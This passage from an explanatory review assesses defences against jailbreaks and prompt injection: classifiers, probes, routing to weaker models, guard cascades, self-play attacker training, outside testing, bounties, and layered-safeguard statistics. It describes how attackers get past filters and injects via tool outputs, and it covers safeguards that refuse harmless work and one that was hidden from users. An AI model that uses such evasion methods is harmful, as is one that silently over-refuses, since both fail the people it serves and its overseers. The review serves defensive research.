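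The second version blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version seems usable, but human red-teamers never attacked it, so the human test and the low refusal rate are evidence about different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons in the human test, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

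Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part contributes on a sample of prompts from the human test. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. A deployer who keeps only a red-team judge as an output filter would lack the prompt classifier, which made the larger difference here.

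### Making the filter cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reported a much cheaper design. A single classifier now reads a reply together with its prompt, because some replies are hard to interpret alone. The system first runs a very cheap check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to this classifier. OpenAI has a similar system that starts with a fast topic filter.

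The cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula that the researchers apply to numbers the main model computes anyway:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

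Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by offering rewards for jailbreaks, as in the earlier work. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half as much detail as the answers from a model without safeguards.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
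|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving is large and well supported. In December 2025 the researchers ran the last system in the table on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe sent only about 5.5% of that traffic to the more expensive classifier. If the first system adds roughly as much cost as the 2025 version did, the last one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

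There is much weaker evidence that it is also harder to jailbreak. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the reward programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

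Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though the second option uses more compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe was trained on labels from another Anthropic classifier, so the difference probably comes from what it reads rather than from those labels. A deployer who wants a second judge that makes different errors should therefore look for one that works differently. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights of each combination on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

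### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to choose which model would answer. If the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers and the product notifies the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

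Routing makes false alarms cheaper, which changes where the threshold should be. Suppose a filter gives a reply the probability $p$ of being harmful, and that this probability is accurate. If it costs $C$ to block a good answer and $H$ to show a harmful one, blocking is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a harmful reply is 99 times as bad as a lost answer, the filter should block any reply with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. Routing can give the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, so the user loses much less. If routing halves the loss from blocking a harmless reply, the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

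Anthropic set the classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the cybersecurity classifiers sometimes block activities they aren't meant to, such as debugging and secure coding. It also says a larger margin limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, since many of them only unlock harmless requests.

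Routing flagged requests to a weaker model is only safe if that model can't do the same harm. Anthropic's launch tests don't fully establish this. In its cybersecurity evaluation, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but flagged requests were refused instead of being passed to Opus 4.8. The test also included no attempts to get around the safeguards. It therefore measures how well the classifiers recognise undisguised requests, but not how much help a determined user could get from the two models together.

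According to Anthropic, an outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Testers who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short time.

The classifier inconvenienced users most in biology, where almost all questions to Fable 5 at first went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still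 go to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5.

A drop in fallbacks may mean the classifier is better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones, or just that it lets more of both through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it doesn't report the rate of harmful requests the classifier misses alongside the 85% figure. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reduced false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

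Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed their answer. Fable 5 originally restricted some help with developing advanced language models without telling the people affected. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Someone who gets a worse answer without an explanation can't report a false alarm, and may blame the model. Hidden safeguards could also mislead outside researchers, who might attribute the safeguard's effects to the model.

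### Trying a prompt on small models first

A filter that checks only the prompt can miss jailbreaks that look harmless, while one that also checks the reply can't run until the large model has written it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes using prompt transfer defensively to avoid both problems. The system gives the prompt to one or more very small "draft" models, which generate several replies. An existing guard then checks the prompt together with these drafts to determine whether the large model should answer.

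The idea depends on prompts for a large model also working on a small one. Prompts generally transfer more easily to weaker models than to stronger ones, and the drafts only have to be harmful enough for the guard to flag, even if they contain no useful instructions. Cai and colleagues made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large open models and collected 4.23 million replies to them from six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied a good deal, but the share of unsafe drafts differed enough between harmful and harmless prompts to tell them apart. The system generates several drafts per prompt so that it can estimate this share.

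The system reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading only the prompt. Compared with the guard reading the large model's reply, it reduced the rate by an average of 17.38% and took 97.07% less time with a 70-billion-parameter model. The time saving must come mainly from blocked prompts, which never reach the large model. Harmless prompts took 0.59% longer.

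The results behind these averages varied widely. The standard deviation of the second improvement was 44.65 percentage points, so large that the system almost certainly did worse than the ordinary guard in some settings. The averages also leave out one of the study's three attack methods, PAIR, which writes prompts most like a person's. All the defences passed 98% of harmless prompts. Blocking the other 2% would be far too much for a busy product, though the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the prompts were different.

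The draft models give the guard more input, but the decision still depends on the guard. A company that used its red-team judge as the guard would have the same difficulty measuring the result as it would with an ordinary output filter.

### Combining guards

Adding a second guard should help if the first misses some attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested how much it helps. The study compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations of the defences against five of the more effective attacks. Some defences check the prompt, some reword it, and some check the reply. A judge that was not one of the guards decided whether each attack had succeeded, so the results avoid the circularity of testing a filter with its own classifier.

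The table shows some of the output guards, which read both the prompt and the reply. Attack success is an average over two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Answer quality is measured on ordinary requests, as the change in how often another language model preferred the defended model's answers to a reference model's. The last column is a rough calculation of what the combinations would achieve if the guards' errors were independent.

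| Output guard | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Reduction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 67.0% | −4.1% | |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% | |
| GuardReasoner | 67.2% | −8.3% | |
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 90.4% |
| All three | 86.7% | −8.9% | 96.8% |

The second guard helps a lot, but the third adds only three percentage points. Two guards together let through 16.3% of the original successes, compared with 9.6% if their errors were unrelated, and the gap is wider with three. The guards evidently miss many of the same attacks. A test of one guard that uses another as the judge would therefore leave out the attacks that both miss.

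Combining different kinds of defence worked better. Two prompt guards followed by LlamaGuard and WildGuard cut attack success by 94.6%, lowered answer quality by 7.8% and added about half a second to each answer. Adding a third output guard and a step that rewords the prompt raised the reduction to 97.4% but added more than two seconds. For companies with little memory to spare, Luo and Han recommend two prompt guards with 7.1 billion parameters in total. These cut attack success by 86.7% with no added delay, the same reduction as three output guards with more than three times as many parameters.

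The combinations also reduced attack success on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 84.8% to 100%. The two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound risky, and the small one rejected 1.2%. Without the guards, neither model rejected any. Both models are small versions. Luo and Han left out the most advanced models because attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs.

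They also considered only single prompts, and chose the five attacks for their success on models without guards. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. A deployer could find some of these by running an attacker model against the complete product and basing its reward on a judge unlike any of the guards.

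## What other precautions can deployers take?

An output filter acts only after the model has started to write a harmful reply. Companies can also train the model on attacks they have found, limit and monitor what customers do, ask for identification before risky uses, and invite outsiders to look for faults. Perez and colleagues argued in 2022 that a company has four advantages over outside attackers: rate limits on outsiders, fuller access to the model, secrecy about how it works, and the chance to act first. Some of these advantages have held up much better than others.

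### How the four advantages have held up

Rate limits have proved a weaker barrier to outsiders than expected. They were supposed to work because a customer can send only so many queries, while a company can test its own model as much as its computers allow. But Yin and colleagues trained their attacker model against OpenAI models through the ordinary public service and within its terms of use. The price of queries, rather than a rate limit, kept them from training it against the strongest OpenAI model.

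A company's fuller access to its own model has become more valuable. Perez and colleagues thought mainly of using it for better attacks. A company can follow gradients, compare replies with private training data, and even use the target model as its own attacker, since a model that has memorised somebody's email address may also be likely to ask about that person. OpenAI did something similar when it built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Access now helps with defence too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the internal activity of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

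Perez and colleagues themselves doubted the value of keeping the model secret, because an attacker can practise on another model that makes similar predictions. Later evidence on transfer supports that doubt. Keeping the safeguards secret may be more useful. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute found some failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to find without this access.

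The precaution that has held up best is for a company to attack its own model before release and train it on the attacks that succeed. GPT-Red is the largest public example. Perez and colleagues had also suggested training the attacker and the target together, so that each keeps improving against the other, and OpenAI's method does this.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

Wallace and colleagues explain that a model trained on attacks collected only once quickly overfits to them, so it resists the attacks it has seen but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In self-play, the attacker and one or more defenders train at the same time, and the attacks change as the defenders improve.

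Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question using web search. The training program picks one place that a real outsider could control, such as the text of a search result, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as leaking a password. The attacker tries injections on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version. The defender then continues its task with that injection in place, and the outcome determines both models' rewards.

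The attacker gets a reward only for causing a valid failure. If it changes something that a real outsider couldn't reach, it gets nothing, even if the attack works. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and for completing the user's task. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could score well by ignoring everything it reads or refusing to work.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had to solve the same problem when they trained a defender against jailbreaks. They mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. If $A$ is the judge's score for how fully a reply satisfies a harmful request, and $H$ is its score for how helpful a reply to a harmless request is, the defender maximises

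$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[1-A\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[H\right]$$

A defender that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first term and close to zero on the second.

OpenAI's early self-play runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders, each robust to different attacks, made it harder for the attacker to rely on one trick, so it had to probe each defender for its particular weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against one defender at a time and found that their attacks became very similar. They warn that this may leave the defender less able to resist new kinds of attack.

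Smaller experiments provide some direct evidence that the contest itself helps. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: an ordinary model with instructions, the same kind of model that could test its attacks first, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker became the most robust and improved fastest. Attackers that trained alone were effective mainly against the defender they had practised on. These experiments used direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model, so they don't show how large the benefit was for GPT-5.6.

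Very few companies could afford GPT-Red's full training run, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. A business that builds on someone else's model can benefit from such training only if the model's developer has done it.

### What it did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against other models, not GPT-5.6. After that training ended, OpenAI had GPT-Red write injections and added them to GPT-5.6's training. It then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and tasks that it had held back.

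GPT-Red's new injections worked less than 4% of the time in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, and the success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set. It also resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

That last improvement can't be attributed entirely to GPT-Red. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to rank its sources of instruction, but not on attacks from a strong attacker model, and much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. A version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would be a much better comparison.

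OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact and didn't make it refuse more legitimate requests. If that is right, this precaution has almost no downside for honest users, which is unusual.

GPT-Red also attacked a finished product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Testing a product this way can reveal faults that the company has to fix outside the model.

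OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the attacker that wrote many of the test attacks also wrote the training attacks. The tests also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. OpenAI calls those results directional, but they don't suggest that training the model to resist injections also made it more resistant to jailbreaks.

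OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. This time, jailbreak resistance also improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

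That comparison may be biased in Astra's favor. At least some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests use prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Astra also did better against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that were considerably different from the training attackers. This is more convincing evidence that Astra learned something general.

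### What outsiders found

The study by Yin and colleagues provides a rough check on OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6. The table compares their results with those from one of OpenAI's older tests, which uses known injections in search results and other tool outputs. All figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Known attacks (OpenAI) | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts |
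|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.4% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.3% | 69.6% | 93.8% |

The three models look almost equally robust against the known attacks but differ greatly against the trained attacker. The tasks were different, and the attacker had trained against Terra and Luna but not Sol, so Sol's real advantage may be smaller than it appears. Still, a customer who chose Luna based on the first column would be badly misled.

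OpenAI's headline figures seem to be for Sol, so the outside results don't contradict them. But those results do show that "GPT-5.6 is robust" is too broad a conclusion. A company that uses a cheaper model in the same family should ask for results on that model.

Luna still seems to be an improvement on older models. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of injections that an attacker splits into fragments, reports average success rates against workplace agents of 37.0% for Luna and 66.7% for GPT-5.1 in email, 7.4% and 44.4% on GitHub, and 0% and 37.0% in Slack. These rates are consistent with as few as 27 cases for each kind of agent, so 7.4% may be just two successes.

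*INFUSE* (2026), a broader benchmark, reports that injections succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5 and 12.6% on GPT-5.4, as one would expect if OpenAI's training was helping. But the rate was lowest, at 8.4%, on the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak agent may fail at the attacker's task just as it fails at other tasks, so a low success rate doesn't always mean good defences.

### Rate limits, monitoring and bans

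Rate limits mainly slow attackers who have to learn from the target, by revising failed prompts or training an attacker model on its replies. They do little against someone who develops prompts on another model and sends only the best ones to the target. They also inconvenience honest customers with heavy or irregular workloads, including safety researchers, although a company can lift the limit for testers it trusts. No study in this literature measures how many attacks rate limits prevent.

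Deployers can also monitor what an account does over time. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, because a single message may look harmless. For accounts it considers higher risk, it also makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and gives the monitoring systems more of the conversation history. These measures should slow attackers who need many attempts and people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts.

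A simple calculation shows why monitoring works better when the model is already hard to attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If $d$ is 5% and $p$ is 3%, the attacker succeeds 38% of the time. If better training cuts $p$ to 0.3%, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. But an attacker with twelve accounts would still have about a 50% chance at the lower $p$, so bans work much better if accounts are hard to replace. Stolen keys undermine bans by giving attackers replacement accounts. The calculation assumes that all attempts are equally likely to work, which isn't true of real attempts.

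The best evidence on monitoring comes from the UK AISI tests. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak for the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have been noticed and eventually banned. That is plausible, but OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, so the tests didn't show how soon a ban would have come or whether the testers could have continued from a new account.

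A company that monitors users across conversations can mistake honest users for attackers. A security professional who asks about software flaws all day can look very much like an attacker, and may find the model less helpful without knowing why. The company's systems also examine more of what people write, which some customers won't accept.

### Verified access

Some requests can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes them. A company can refuse these by default and allow them for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI does this for advanced cybersecurity work through its Daybreak programme. For the release of Astra, it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced capabilities first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, one tier of the programme.

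Verification slows people who rely on anonymous or disposable accounts. It also lets a company set stricter limits for unverified users, since legitimate specialists can get help through verified access. It doesn't stop jailbreaks from working on the ordinary version of the model, and a stolen verified account would be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one.

OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Verification is probably hardest for students, independent researchers and small firms, who may struggle to prove that they need access. Nobody has published a comparison of misuse with and without a verification programme, so the case for one is based mostly on reasoning.

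For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, because it would rise whether they caught more attackers or blocked more harmless work. OpenAI accepts that honest users will notice the difference and lets them easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

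### Outside testing before release

Outside testers can find faults that a company's own staff have overlooked. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer, and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed faults by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, and retraining classifiers. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

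When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This kind of testing has very little effect on honest users, though it may delay a release. It protects against the attacks that testers find and similar ones, but can't guarantee that no others remain. In 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By then, OpenAI had worked with the institute for about a year, though the earlier tests had focused on biology.

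Most of the detail about the 2025 tests comes from OpenAI. UK AISI and NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, confirm that they took part, but they direct readers to the companies' posts for the findings. A company has an interest in describing faults it has already fixed, so a separate report from the testers would be better evidence.

Private testing companies now have their own attacker models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one of them, Gray Swan, used an attacker called Shade against the Beam model in 85 recorded coding and personal-assistant tasks. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so another company's model could look safer than Claude just because Shade had learned Claude's weaknesses. The technical report warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between models.

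### Bounties and fast patching

A bounty pays outsiders to report attacks they might otherwise publish, sell or use. F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a public bounty that OpenAI opened in April 2026 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the newsletter is a weak source and gives no results. Anthropic's reward programmes provide better evidence because the company published the attempts and the serious jailbreaks, which lets readers compare defences.

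Bounties place no direct burden on ordinary users. They are most useful against universal jailbreaks, which are rare enough to be worth a large reward and clear enough to judge. They are less useful for prompt injection in a particular business's product, because outside researchers may not have access to the product. A bounty programme that receives few reports is also hard to interpret, since the model may be robust or skilled people may have had better-paid work.

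Jailbreak reports are useful only if the company acts on them. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes its safeguards and tests the jailbreak again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, for Astra, the company also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods so that a new model wouldn't bring back old faults. OpenAI has a team that can respond at any hour, and it also searches for jailbreaks itself. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on data-centre chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

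How quickly a company can patch a fault depends on the type of fault. CAISI's attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct in a day. A jailbreak usually has no single line of code to correct. The company can quickly train a classifier to recognise it, at the risk of blocking similar harmless requests, or wait and train the next model to resist it. Patching works better against people who copy a published prompt than against a trained attacker model.

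### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Companies combine these precautions because each has gaps. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth, and finds that combining safeguards in training, at release and afterwards gives stronger protection. If the model's training lets through 10% of attacks and a filter lets through 10%, the two together let through 1% only if the filter works equally well on the attacks that get past the training.

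That is right only if the two layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same prompts:

$$\text{share let through} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses on its own, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of that layer's results, counting a missed attack as 1 and a blocked one as 0.

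Correlation can arise even if the layers are unrelated, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are well disguised, and each layer misses 46% of those and 1% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 4.2%, four times the multiplied estimate, and $\rho$ is 0.36. The second layer is still worth having because it more than halves the number of successful attacks, though it doesn't achieve the 90% cut that multiplying would predict.

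An attacker who can adapt makes the calculation harder still. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that researchers often confuse:

- **The same request** gets past each layer, when the attacker writes a different prompt for each one.
- **The same prompt** gets past both layers, which is the case the formula describes.
- **The complete system** fails when somebody attacks all the layers together.

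Deployers can test the whole system under attack, because tests of its separate parts don't reliably predict the risk they face. For example, when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, its testers at first thought two software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time.

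Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old and weakly protected open model. Against an automated search with information about which safeguard it faced, a separate guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Estimates that combined separate tests of each safeguard overstated the protection from the full stack wherever the data allowed a clear comparison.

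The separate tests also underestimated how often the stack would refuse harmless test prompts, predicting 60% when the actual rate was 83%. Those prompts were probably harder than ordinary traffic, but no company could sell a product that refused harmless requests this often. If the layers refused many of the same prompts, the actual rate would tend to be lower than an estimate made by multiplying their separate results. It was higher, so the layers probably interfered with each other, for instance when one changed the prompt that the next one read.

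The study couldn't show that the layers shared a technical weakness. The requests that succeeded overlapped about as much between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards as between any two layers. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. This makes little practical difference to a deployer, because overlapping failures do the same damage whatever causes them.

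Buying the second layer from another company may not solve the problem either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which models from different vendors usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Layers that use different information seem a better choice. For example, an identity check doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, so a jailbreak won't get past it. But a stolen account might defeat the identity check, the rate limit and the ban at once.

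A company has to test its complete product by attacking it, preferably with more than one kind of attacker. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attacker model that rewrites its own prompts, the share of attacks that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even though the new attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget.
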